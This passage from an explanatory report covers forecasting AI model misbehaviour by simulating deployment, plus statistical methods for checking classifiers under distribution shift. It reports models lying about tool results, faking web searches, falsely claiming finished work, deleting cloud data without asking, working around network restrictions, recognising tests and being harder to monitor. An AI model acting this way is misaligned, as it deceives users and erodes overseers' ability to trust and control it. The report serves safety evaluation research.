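Changes to the prompt have had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their findings and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of the simulators' habits became more like people's, but the overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. When Chen told simulators that they could disengage, the overall bias fell by a factor of five, but the simulators also became more resistant when playing customers who would have bought. Newer models may not solve the problem by themselves, because Zhou and colleagues found that,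 outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better at imitating users.

Tallam proposes checking a simulator against real records from the same product before using its results to decide whether to launch. The check would cover how simulated users behave, how they react to the agent, and whether they favour the same version of the agent as real users do. No such records exist before a first launch, so Tallam recommends treating the simulation as a rehearsal and following it with a small live pilot. A company with an earlier release can also replay recorded conversations from that release to the new model, which preserves the users' own wording.

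## Can inputs to an earlier model stand in for inputs to the next one?

When a new model replaces an old one in the same chatbot, most of its users have used the old one, and many will ask for similar things. OpenAI has tested how well recorded conversations with the old model predict the new model's behaviour. For successive GPT-5 models in ChatGPT, changes in the inputs caused moderate forecast errors. The largest errors came from differences between the test software and the real product.

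### How deployment simulation works

Marcus Williams and colleagues at OpenAI describe the method, deployment simulation, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They draw a random sample of user messages from recent use of the old model. For each message, they keep the conversation up to and including that message, called the conversation prefix, and delete the rest. The new model then writes the next reply.

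The researchers run an automated audit of these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and add any they find to a list. Another language model, the grader, then checks every reply against the list using fixed instructions. If it flags 20 replies in 100,000 for harassment, the forecast is 20 per 100,000. After the release, the researchers run the same grader on the new model's real replies and compare the two rates.

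Let $r(X \to Y)$ be the rate of some misbehaviour when model $X$ answers prefixes from model $Y$'s users, and let $r(X)$ be the rate when $X$ is in real use. The forecast assumes that

$$r(X) \approx r(X \to Y)$$

Testing the new model on a sample of inputs to the earlier one estimates the same weighted sum, but takes the weights from past use. Nobody has to define regions, because each kind of request appears in the sample about as often as it did in use, and the failure rates come from the new model's replies. The method replaces the proxy assumption with a more plausible one, that people will have the same mixture of conversations with the new model as with the old one.

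Models often recognise tests and may behave differently in them, and real prefixes help with this problem too. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort conversations into real use and tests, it labelled 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests. In each of six groups of standard evaluations, it labelled at least 98.9% as tests.

### Forecasts for the GPT-5 series

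The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. All were "Thinking" models, which reason in writing before they reply.

| Model | Dates of the conversations | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August to 11 November 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November to 9 December 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 to 26 March 2026 | 700,000 |

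Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or unsafe help with self-harm. The other nine concerned the model's conduct, for instance inventing a tool's results.

The team made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, improved their software after the release, and registered revised forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The measurement dates imply that GPT-5.4 was released on 5 March, a day before the first registration, but the main results use the revised forecasts. These are not a true advance prediction, since they came after the release, but the team could not have adjusted them to fit the results.

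The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One uses "Challenging Prompts", past conversations that OpenAI selected because they had made earlier models misbehave. The other assumes every rate will be the same as it was for the previous model.

The simulation did best at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Across the three changes of model, the real rate of some disallowed content changed at least 1.5-fold in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts in 7. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

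Extremist content accounts for three of the 13 cases and for much of the gap between the two methods. None of the Challenging Prompts produced any, so that method wrongly predicted no change in all three cases. Without them, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the Challenging Prompts score 7. The simulation's success on extremism is also weak evidence, because its forecasts of about 1.3 per 100,000 probably come from only two or three flagged replies each.

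### The comparison with unchanged rates

The next table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
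| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools became more than three times as common, and the forecast was within 5% of the new rate. The method did much worse on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. That forecast was 21 times too low, so a developer who relied on it would have expected the behaviour almost to vanish, when its rate actually tripled.

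Before they saw the outcomes, Williams and colleagues had chosen a score for comparing the methods. If a behaviour appears in a share $\hat\theta$ of real replies and the forecast was $p$, the score is

$$-\left[\hat\theta \ln p + (1-\hat\theta)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

Lower scores are better, and errors on common behaviours usually count for more than equally large relative errors on rare ones. The simulation beat the assumption of unchanged rates on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that if neither method were better, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two-thirds of the time. The gain on lying about tools and the loss on fabricated facts almost cancelled out, and the loss on calculator hacking was larger than any remaining gain.

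The simulation did better against Challenging Prompts, scoring lower on 6 of 9 behaviours (p = 0.047). But the researchers corrected mistakes in both comparisons after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat this result as confirmatory. One correction made the comparison with unchanged rates less favourable to their method.

They also report a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of the forecast and real rates across 60 pairs of behaviour and model. Even a crude forecast would correlate well, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others with every model. Calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about a factor of 1.5 for both.

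Unlike repeating the old rates, the simulation can predict a change. For the 11 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation's estimate was closer than the old rate on 8. That is useful, but the old rate is bound to do badly on behaviours that changed, and nobody knows before a release which ones will, so a developer has to start from the forecasts. In the published figures, eight forecasts for GPT-5.4 differ from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of 1.5 or more, and five of those are in the right direction. The other three were for harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking, which were forecast to fall but became more common.

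Part of the problem is that the simulation has a bias that affects every model run in it. Developers can reduce this bias by comparing simulations of the new and old models, as OpenAI now does. The comparison gives a relative change, which is often enough to decide whether to release the new model, but estimating reliability also requires the rate itself.

### Changed inputs or an unfaithful copy of the product

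A forecast can be wrong because people sent the new model different conversations, or because the test software didn't reproduce the conditions in which the model works. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then ran it in simulation again, this time on prefixes from its own users. The ratio of the forecast to the real rate splits into two factors:

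$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The factor $r(5.4 \to 5.2)/r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ compares the same model in the same test software on old and new prefixes, so it measures the effect of changed inputs. The factor $r(5.4 \to 5.4)/r(5.4)$ compares simulation with reality for the same model and the same users, so it measures how faithful the test software is. The two factors can cancel, so if changed inputs double the estimate and the test software halves it, the forecast will be exactly right by luck.

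Changed inputs mattered less than the researchers expected. If the software had been perfectly faithful, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The software must therefore have contributed a factor of at least eight to the 21-fold error on calculator hacking.

The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the program they used to generate replies and the one that runs ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed it. Tools cause a more lasting problem. A web search repeated weeks later can return different pages, and a file that the old model read may have changed. Calculator hacking involves the browser, so it may be especially sensitive to these differences.

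The result is encouraging for using old inputs, but it comes from one model change in one product, with the two samples taken about six weeks apart. A 2.5-fold error is also larger than most of the changes the method is supposed to detect.

In a long conversation, the prefix includes the old model's earlier replies as well as the user's messages. If GPT-5.2 misunderstood a request, the user's next message may be a complaint that GPT-5.4 would never have received. Simulating several turns could correct this, but preliminary trials brought no meaningful improvement. This approach would also require simulated users, which have the weaknesses described in the previous section.

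### Which weeks to sample

Conversations from a long period cover more kinds of use and average out seasonal changes, such as a drop in homework questions during school holidays. Conversations from the last few weeks are closer to what the next model will receive. Williams and colleagues used a long period but later concluded that recent data might have been better.

They came to this view after measuring how much the rates varied from week to week while the same model was in use. This variation was larger than the difference between one model and the next for the typical behaviour, but smaller for the behaviours that varied most. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those weeks, which could have altered their behaviour without any change in what users asked.

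The variation also limits how long a forecast stays useful. The researchers checked the GPT-5.4 forecasts on conversations from 7 to 21 days after release. A forecast that was correct for those two weeks could be wrong a month later, even if the model hadn't changed.

### The smallest rate the method can detect

If a misbehaviour occurs at rate $r$ and the simulation produces $N$ independent replies, the probability that at least one reply shows it is

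$$1 - (1-r)^N$$

For 200,000 replies, this gives:

| True rate | Expected number of cases | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 86% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.02 | 2% |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit for these experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages. Developers would need about 600,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that rare, and many more to estimate its rate with any precision.

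Failures below the limit can still happen often. At the 2.6 billion ChatGPT messages a day that Chatterji and colleagues counted in mid-2025, a failure that occurs once in 10 million messages would happen about 260 times a day, yet a simulation of a million replies would have only about a 10% chance of finding it. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the prefixes likely to cause failures and correcting for this in the calculation. That would lower the limit for failures whose triggers already appear in the logs. OpenAI still relies on targeted tests for the rest.

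Finding a new kind of misbehaviour also depends on the audit. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers audited about 700,000 real conversations, found no new kind, and concluded that none had occurred at a rate above about 1 in 35,000. At that rate they would expect about 20 cases, and the chance of fewer than ten is 0.5%. The conclusion assumes that the audit catches any kind of misbehaviour that appears at least ten times. The evidence for this assumption is thin, consisting of a retrospective finding that an audit of simulated replies would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it.

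The grader's mistakes also limit how accurate the forecast can be. Suppose it wrongly flags 1 harmless reply in 100,000. A behaviour with a true rate of 1 in a million would then appear 11 times as common as it is. Comparing the forecast with real use wouldn't reveal this, because the same grader makes the same mistakes on both. A good match shows that the researchers predicted the rate of flagged replies, which equals the true rate of misbehaviour only if the grader is accurate.

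### Conversations left out of the sample

Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from people who allow OpenAI to improve its models with their data. They left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and conversations from OpenAI employees and ChatGPT Enterprise customers. They also left out use of the programming agent Codex and requests that other companies' software sends through the API.

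Some conversations were left out to protect privacy, and those with attachments were left out for technical reasons. The omitted uses probably differ from ordinary chat. Summarizing an attached contract, for example, gives a model different opportunities to fabricate facts than suggesting a recipe does. If the omitted conversations made up 30% of use and had three times the failure rate of the rest, the overall rate would be 1.6 times the forecast. The check after release could not detect this because it left out the same conversations.

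### Public conversations from WildChat

Outside researchers have no access to OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method with WildChat. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected its original version, a million conversations with over 2.5 million turns, from users who had agreed to share them.

The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when the prefixes came from OpenAI's recent logs. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, versus 50% for guessing. This is better than one might expect from conversations two or three years old, but too weak to support a decision about a single behaviour.

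Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. They found that 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The errors were about 37 times larger for six behaviours connected with tools and longer tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished work. WildChat has few conversations of that kind. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

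WildChat can also serve as a common test for different companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. They compared their ranking with one from Petri, a tool by the AI company Anthropic that generates artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, which agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs.

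This agreement is hard to interpret. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mostly measure everyday faults, such as overconfidence, which would make the ranking less informative about serious ones. They also worry that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Repeating the test with another judge hardly changed the ranking, but that judge was also an OpenAI model. Even a correct ranking doesn't show how often each model will fail with its own company's users.

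### Later use at OpenAI

OpenAI now includes simulations in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gave forecasts for that model in April and warned that some had significant biases. In July, OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.6 system card that it could not fairly check those forecasts because it had changed the simulation software too much since April. The GPT-5.5 forecasts therefore lack the comparison that makes the method trustworthy.

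The published forecast for harassment fell from 56 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.5 in April to 8.6 for Sol, a version of GPT-5.6, in July. A comparison of simulations found no significant difference between the two models in this category, so most of the sixfold drop probably comes from changes in the software or the grading. Developers who want to check a forecast need to keep the old versions of the software and the grading.

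The newer software seems more faithful. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own users' conversations, the median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for other misbehaviour. Chance could explain most of the errors for disallowed content, but not all of those for other misbehaviour.

### Long tasks, new abilities and first releases

An agent that writes software may use tools hundreds of times in one task. Developers can't safely let an unreleased model repeat such a task on real systems, because it might delete data or leak secrets. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 Codex tasks that OpenAI employees had given to GPT-5.4.

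At first the imitation was poor. When a third model was asked to pick the real recording from a pair, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the model simulating the tools the original recording, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool results and read-only access to some network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the third model could not tell the recordings apart. The original recording helps less when the new model takes a different approach from the old one, which is also when new kinds of failure are most likely. In the test for GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was 42%.

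The simulation for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card indicated that Sol would perform seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of Sol's use inside OpenAI found an increase of similar size. This is good evidence that the method can work for agents, though some of the prefixes came from an early version of Sol, which made the forecast easier than one based only on GPT-5.5.

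In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 internal Codex tasks. The graders for earlier models relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI reports in its system card that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Part of the drop could therefore be due to misbehaviour that the grader missed.

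Old recordings are least useful when a model can do something its predecessor couldn't. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, that failed in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. In one task, it spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on its network access, where earlier models had given up. Recordings of those earlier models would end at that point, so they would contain no examples of what a model does when it keeps going.

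New features and new users cause similar gaps. ChatGPT received a rush of image requests in 2025, for example, and a company that starts selling its chatbot to schools may have few messages from children in its old logs. Developers could give those messages more weight, but only if they can identify them and there are enough to be representative. Williams and colleagues say their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

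Developers of a first release could take prefixes from a similar product or from WildChat, but without logs of their own they could not measure the error beforehand. OpenAI's staff made all the comparisons with real use described here. These cover only the company's own models, and outsiders cannot repeat them without its private data. Williams and colleagues have asked other laboratories to test how well public conversations predict the behaviour of their own models, which would show whether WildChat works for products other than ChatGPT.

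## How can live inputs be used to check and correct the weights?

After release, developers can compare the inputs a model receives with its training data. They can start earlier by running a small pilot, or by feeding the model real inputs without acting on its answers. Unlabelled inputs are enough to check and correct the weights, because a region's weight depends only on how many inputs fall in it. Checking the failure rates requires labels, so developers have to decide which inputs are worth labelling.

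### Testing for a mismatch

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could plausibly have come from the same distribution. If the regions are already defined, developers can compare the counts in each region. Suppose 10 of the first 100 live road signs are in snow. If snow's true weight were 1%, as in the training data, the chance of seeing 10 or more would be less than one in ten million, so developers can be confident that the training weight is wrong for these inputs.

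Many kinds of image have no obvious regions to count. Developers can then train a second classifier to tell training inputs from live ones. They mix equal numbers of both, train on part of the mixture and test on the rest. If the two distributions are identical, no classifier can beat 50% accuracy except by luck. If they differ, the best possible accuracy is

$$\frac{1 + \delta}{2}$$

where $\delta$ is the total variation distance between them. For the snowier fleet, $\delta$ is 0.10, so even a perfect classifier would reach only 55%, by guessing "training" for clear weather and "live" for rain or snow. Telling 55% from 50% reliably takes about 1,100 test images (for a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 95% chance of detection). The simple count needed far fewer because accuracy gives every correct guess the same credit, although a snowy image is much stronger evidence than a clear one.

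A more basic limitation of these tests is that they raise alarms but do not directly estimate an error rate, as Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) point out in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*. A shift from clear weather to rain can give the same $\delta$ as one towards snow, even though the rain hardly changes the failure probability. With enough data, a test will detect shifts that don't matter.

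Checking the weights against live inputs can miss small shifts that matter. If the model always fails in a region of weight 0.001, that region adds 0.001 to the failure probability, almost a quarter of the road-sign developers' original estimate of 0.00415. Such a region is as hard to observe as rare misbehaviour in a simulation. Developers need about 3,000 independent live inputs for a 95% chance of seeing even one from the region, and they would learn very little from one sighting about how common the region is.

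### Watching for sudden changes

A change-point detector checks a stream of inputs for the moment when its distribution changes. One standard method keeps a running score $S_t$ that rises when an input is more typical of a suspected new profile $q$ than of the old profile $p$:

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln\frac{q(x_t)}{p(x_t)}\right)$$

To detect a rise in snowy signs from 1% to 10%, the road-sign developers would add 2.30 to the score for each snowy sign and subtract 0.095 for every other sign. They might set the alarm to go off when the score reaches 9.21. If signs were independent, false alarms would be at least 10,000 signs apart on average, and the alarm would go off roughly 65 signs after the change.

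But signs aren't independent, because a car that passes one sign in snow will probably pass the next one in snow too. Four snowy signs in a row are enough to trigger this alarm, so it would go off in the first snowstorm of any winter. The developers could treat each day as one input, which would make false alarms rarer but detection slower. Ordinary two-sample tests have the same problem, because 1,000 signs from one week contain much less information about the weather than 1,000 spread over a year.

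### Inputs unlike any seen so far

Live data can also help developers estimate how often the model will receive inputs of a kind they have never seen. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

$$\hat u = \frac{n_1}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs so far and $n_1$ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. To see why this works, remove one input at random from the collection. It is unlike all the others only if its kind appeared once, which has probability $n_1/n$. The next input should be new about as often.

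Suppose the road-sign developers sort 10,000 live images by weather, light, type of road and type of sign, and 40 combinations appear exactly once. The chance that the next image shows a combination not yet seen in use is then about 0.004. If the training data include 25 of those 40 combinations, the chance that the next image shows a combination found in neither the live images nor the training data is about 15 in 10,000, or 0.0015. If the model failed on all such images, they would add about 0.0015 to its failure probability.

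The estimate depends on how finely the developers divide the inputs. If they distinguished only three kinds of weather, they would soon have seen each kind many times and the estimate would be 0. If they compared images pixel by pixel, every image would be unique and the estimate would be 1. The divisions should therefore match differences that could plausibly affect the model. The estimate also assumes independent inputs from an unchanging profile, so developers cannot use July data to predict how many new kinds of input will appear in January.

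Ecologists use the same formula to estimate how many animals belong to undiscovered species. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) mentions a proposal by the software researcher Böhme to treat all software testing as the discovery of species, so that testers can borrow ecologists' statistics.

### Counting live inputs

The simplest correction is to replace each training weight with the region's share of live inputs, $\hat w_i' = n_i/n$. If 1,000 independent live signs include 600 in clear weather, 300 in rain and 100 in snow, the estimated failure probability becomes 0.0221, and the developers don't have to label any of the signs to calculate it. If the failure rates are exactly right, sampling error in the weights gives the estimate a 95% confidence interval of about 0.018 to 0.026. Even the lower end is more than four times the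 original estimate.

They did have to identify the weather in each image, though, and small mistakes matter when a region is rare. Suppose snow's true share is 1%, and an automatic snow detector finds 90% of the snowy images but also flags 2% of the others. The estimated share would be 2.9%, almost three times the true share.

Counting corrects only the weights, so the estimate will still be too low if snow on the new routes is heavier than in the training images.

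### Updating a density estimate during use

For models that use very small regions, Zhao and colleagues suggest estimating the operational profile while the system runs, with a kernel density estimate that each new input updates. In a simple version, every new input $X_t$ adds a bump $K_h$ of width $h$, and all the older bumps shrink slightly:

$$\hat p_t(x) = (1-a)\,\hat p_{t-1}(x) + a\,K_h(x - X_t)$$

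The constant $a$ sets how quickly old inputs lose weight in the estimate. With $a = 0.001$, half the weight still comes from the old profile 693 inputs after a sudden change. With $a = 0.02$, that takes only about 35 inputs, but the estimate is then based on the equivalent of about 100 inputs, so an estimated snow share of 10% could easily be wrong by 6 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend adding a change-point detector. Developers can then use a small $a$ until the detector raises an alarm, at which point they can discard the old data and restart the estimate.

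The method is hard to apply to images because they have many dimensions. Zhao and colleagues list two difficulties with such data. It is hard to choose the bandwidth, which becomes a matrix, and to store and query the data fast enough. Faster algorithms help with the second difficulty, but images still have to be compressed before their density can be estimated.

### Reweighting labelled examples

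Developers can also leave their labelled examples as they are and change how much each one counts. If $p(x)$ is the density of the labelled data and $q(x)$ the density of live inputs, the importance weight of example $x_j$ is $r(x_j) = q(x_j)/p(x_j)$, and the estimated failure probability is

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r(x_j)\, I(x_j)$$

where $I(x_j)$ is 1 if the model errs on the example and 0 otherwise.

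This is correct under two conditions. The shift must be a covariate shift, meaning that the right label for a given input has not changed. The labelled data must cover every part of the input space where live inputs fall.

The classifier that distinguishes training inputs from live ones can supply the weights. If it was trained on equal numbers of both and gives a probability $c(x)$ that an image is live, the importance weight is $c(x)/(1-c(x))$. A snowy image should get $c = 0.909$, which makes its weight $0.909/0.091$, or 10. This works only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate, and small errors near 1 change the weight a lot. If the classifier gave the snowy image 0.95 instead of 0.909, the weight would be 19.

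Unequal weights reduce the amount of information in the data. A common measure of what remains is the effective sample size,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j r_j\right)^2}{\sum_j r_j^2}$$

Suppose the road-sign developers have 10,000 labelled images in the training proportions.

| Region | Labelled images | Importance weight | Sum of weights | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 7,000 | 0.857 | 6,000 | 5,143 |
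| Rain | 2,900 | 1.034 | 3,000 | 3,103 |
| Snow | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 10,000 | 18,246 |

The effective sample size is $10{,}000^2/18{,}246$, or about 5,480, but only 100 of the images show snow, which causes nine-tenths of the failures. At a failure rate of 0.2, the developers should expect about 20 errors among those 100 images, and sampling error in that count gives the estimated failure probability a standard error of 0.004. They could get the same precision by labelling about 1,330 randomly chosen live images. The usual formula overstates the value of the data by a factor of four here because it ignores where the failures occur.

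### Correcting the shares of classes

Under label shift, the inputs within each class stay the same, so developers can work out the new class shares from the model's own answers, even though some of those answers are wrong. Let $C_{ij}$ be the probability that the model answers $i$ when the true class is $j$, measured on labelled test data. If $\pi_j'$ is the unknown live share of class $j$, the share of live inputs that receive answer $i$ is

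$$\mu_i = \sum_j C_{ij}\,\pi_j'$$

The developers observe $\mu_i$, know $C_{ij}$ and solve for $\pi_j'$. With two classes, this gives

$$\pi' = \frac{\mu - b}{a - b}$$

where $\mu$ is the share of inputs the model flags, $a$ is the share of true cases it flags and $b$ is the share of other inputs it flags by mistake.

For example, a classifier of tissue images flags 90% of tumours and 5% of healthy samples. At a new hospital it flags 22% of images, so the true share of tumours is $(0.22 - 0.05)/(0.90 - 0.05)$, or 20%. Its failure probability there is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.06, compared with 0.055 on the training data, where 10% of images showed tumours.

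The method needs a reasonably good classifier. If $a$ and $b$ were 0.55 and 0.45, the formula would multiply any error in $\mu$ by ten. If they were equal, it would give no answer.

The method can also go badly wrong if something other than the share of tumours changes. Suppose the share at the new hospital is still 10%, but a blurrier scanner makes the classifier flag 12% of healthy samples. It would then flag 19.8% of all images. Because the formula assumes that any increase comes from extra tumours, it would put their share at 17.4%. The developers would estimate a failure probability of 0.059, but the true figure would be 0.118. Unlabelled images alone may not show which kind of shift has occurred, but a few dozen labelled ones from the new hospital would help.

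### Choosing which live inputs to label

The simplest way to use a labelling budget is to label a random sample of live inputs and count the errors. This requires no assumption about the kind of shift, but it is inefficient when errors are rare. With a failure probability of 0.0221, a random sample of 200 would contain about four errors, and the standard error of the estimated probability would be almost half the probability itself.

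Developers who know roughly where the errors are can get a more precise estimate from the same number of labels. In stratified sampling, they divide the live inputs into groups, label some from each, and weight each group's error rate $f_i$ by its share $w_i$ of all the inputs. For a fixed total number of labels, the best number to label in each group is proportional to $w_i\sqrt{f_i(1-f_i)}$. With 1,000 labels, the road-sign developers should label about 240 signs in clear weather, 260 in rain and 500 in snow. The standard error would be 0.0025, and a random sample would need almost 3,400 labels to match it. If their old failure rates are far from the current ones, the estimate is still unbiased, but the method saves fewer labels or none.

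Li and colleagues were among the first to study this problem for neural networks. Dong and colleagues later wrote that they knew of only two works that explicitly considered the operational profile when testing machine-learning components: Li's study and *Operation is the hardest teacher*. Li and colleagues give the example of a hospital that wants to test a foreign supplier's model on its own patients. The hospital can easily collect scans, but confirming whether a growth is malignant may take a biopsy, so any reduction in the number of labels needed is worthwhile.

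One of the two methods tested divides inputs into three strata by the model's confidence: the most confident 80%, the next 10% and the least confident 10%. It takes 20% of the labels from the first stratum and 40% from each of the other two. On handwritten digits, this cut the variance of the estimate to between 20% and 38% of the variance under random sampling.

Li and colleagues then trained models on images with two digits' labels swapped, for instance 0 and 8, so that the models made many confident mistakes. The variance rose to between 2.9 and 3.8 times that of random sampling. This is about what one would expect if confidence were useless. If the error rate were the same in all three strata, the ratio would be

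$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.2} + \frac{0.1^2}{0.4} + \frac{0.1^2}{0.4} = 3.25$$

because the largest stratum supplies most of the estimate but gets only a fifth of the labels. Taking labels in proportion to each stratum's size would have avoided the loss, but would also have given up much of the gain.

Their other method chooses which inputs to label so that the sample resembles the whole collection. It compares them using the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, which summarise the features extracted from each image. The algorithm divides the range of each neuron's output into 20 sections and starts with 30 random inputs. It then repeatedly draws 300 random groups of five and adds the group that brings the sample's distribution over these sections closest to that of the whole collection. In 20 experiments on digits, photographs and steering angles, the estimate's variance was 38% to 71% of that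 from random sampling, so about half as many labels gave the same precision.

*Operation is the hardest teacher* tested this second method on five pairs of classifier and dataset, with less favourable results. The method was clearly more precise than random sampling on one pair, but the differences on the other four were small enough to be due to chance.

### Looking for errors without biasing the estimate

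A good classifier makes few errors on a representative sample of its inputs, so the sample gives developers little to learn from. *Operation is the hardest teacher* tested a digit classifier with 99% accuracy and found no errors in 18 of 30 small random samples. It proposes a method, DeepEST, that deliberately looks for inputs the classifier gets wrong and adjusts the accuracy estimate to account for this selection.

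DeepEST chooses one input at a time. With probability 0.8, it favours inputs that seem likely to cause errors, because the model has low confidence or because they are far from the training data. With probability 0.2, it chooses at random from all the remaining inputs. Let $N$ be the size of the collection, $s$ the set of inputs already labelled, $q_i$ the probability of choosing input $i$ next, and $y_i$ equal to 1 if the model errs on it and 0 otherwise. The estimate of the failure probability from each step is

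$$z = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{j \in s} y_j + \frac{y_i}{q_i}\right)$$

and the final estimate is the average over all the steps. Dividing by $q_i$ removes the bias. An input that is ten times as likely to be chosen counts a tenth as much, so the expected value of $y_i/q_i$ is exactly the number of errors among the inputs not yet labelled.

The next table shows averages over 30 runs with 200 labels each. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Precision is the inverse of the mean squared error, relative to random sampling, so figures above 1 are better than random sampling. The combined version uses both confidence and distance from the training data.

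| Classifier and data | True error rate | Errors found: random | Errors found: confidence | Errors found: combined | Precision: confidence | Precision: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet5, MNIST | 1.0% | 1.9 | 44.6 | 11.9 | 0.81 | 7.9 |
| LeNet5, MNIST | 1.3% | 2.8 | 65.1 | 24.1 | 0.63 | 16.8 |
| ConvNet12, CIFAR-10 | 19.3% | 37.9 | 106.1 | 70.8 | 0.63 | 2.8 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 6.4% | 12.6 | 85.0 | 24.9 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
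| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 29.5% | 57.3 | 131.2 | 108.7 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

The confidence-based version found the most errors, up to about 24 times as many as random sampling, but its estimates were less precise on all five pairs. The combined version found 1.9 to 8.7 times as many errors as random sampling and was more precise on three pairs. The precision figures are rough because there were only 30 runs.

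The loss of precision follows from the formula. In a collection of 10,000 inputs, one that looks safe may have a probability of only 0.00002 of being chosen next. If it is chosen and the model errs on it, that error adds 0.025 to the final estimate, compared with 0.005 for an error in a random sample of 200. The estimate is right on average, but a single run can be far off when the model makes confident mistakes.

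### Recent sampling methods

Later researchers have combined these ideas. *DeepSample* (2024) compared five new sampling techniques with three earlier ones, for both classification and regression. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro divide live inputs into strata and, within each, favour inputs where the model's scores suggest an error. They designed the method for teams that must choose all the inputs to label in one batch and cannot adjust their choices as labels come in.

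The gain in precision over random sampling varied widely. With 100 labels on MNIST, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro reduced the mean squared error by a factor of 9.0, compared with 7.8 for favouring likely errors without strata. On a private dataset with an error rate of 0.44%, the factor was 6.3 with 500 labels. On CIFAR-10, where errors are common, it was about 1.6. In a few cases the strata reduced the gain. With 80 labels on another set of digits, the factor was 2.2 with strata and 3.4 without.

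These are representative settings from a larger search, and a team without labels couldn't know in advance which setting would work best. The experiments also used ordinary test sets, where a model's scores are usually a good guide to its errors. Li's experiment with swapped labels better indicates what can happen when the scores aren't a good guide.

Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, add a second model, which labels every live input cheaply. Its labels may be wrong, so people label a sample and the method uses the difference as a correction. In the simplest version, with a random sample of $n$ inputs from a collection of $N$, the estimate is

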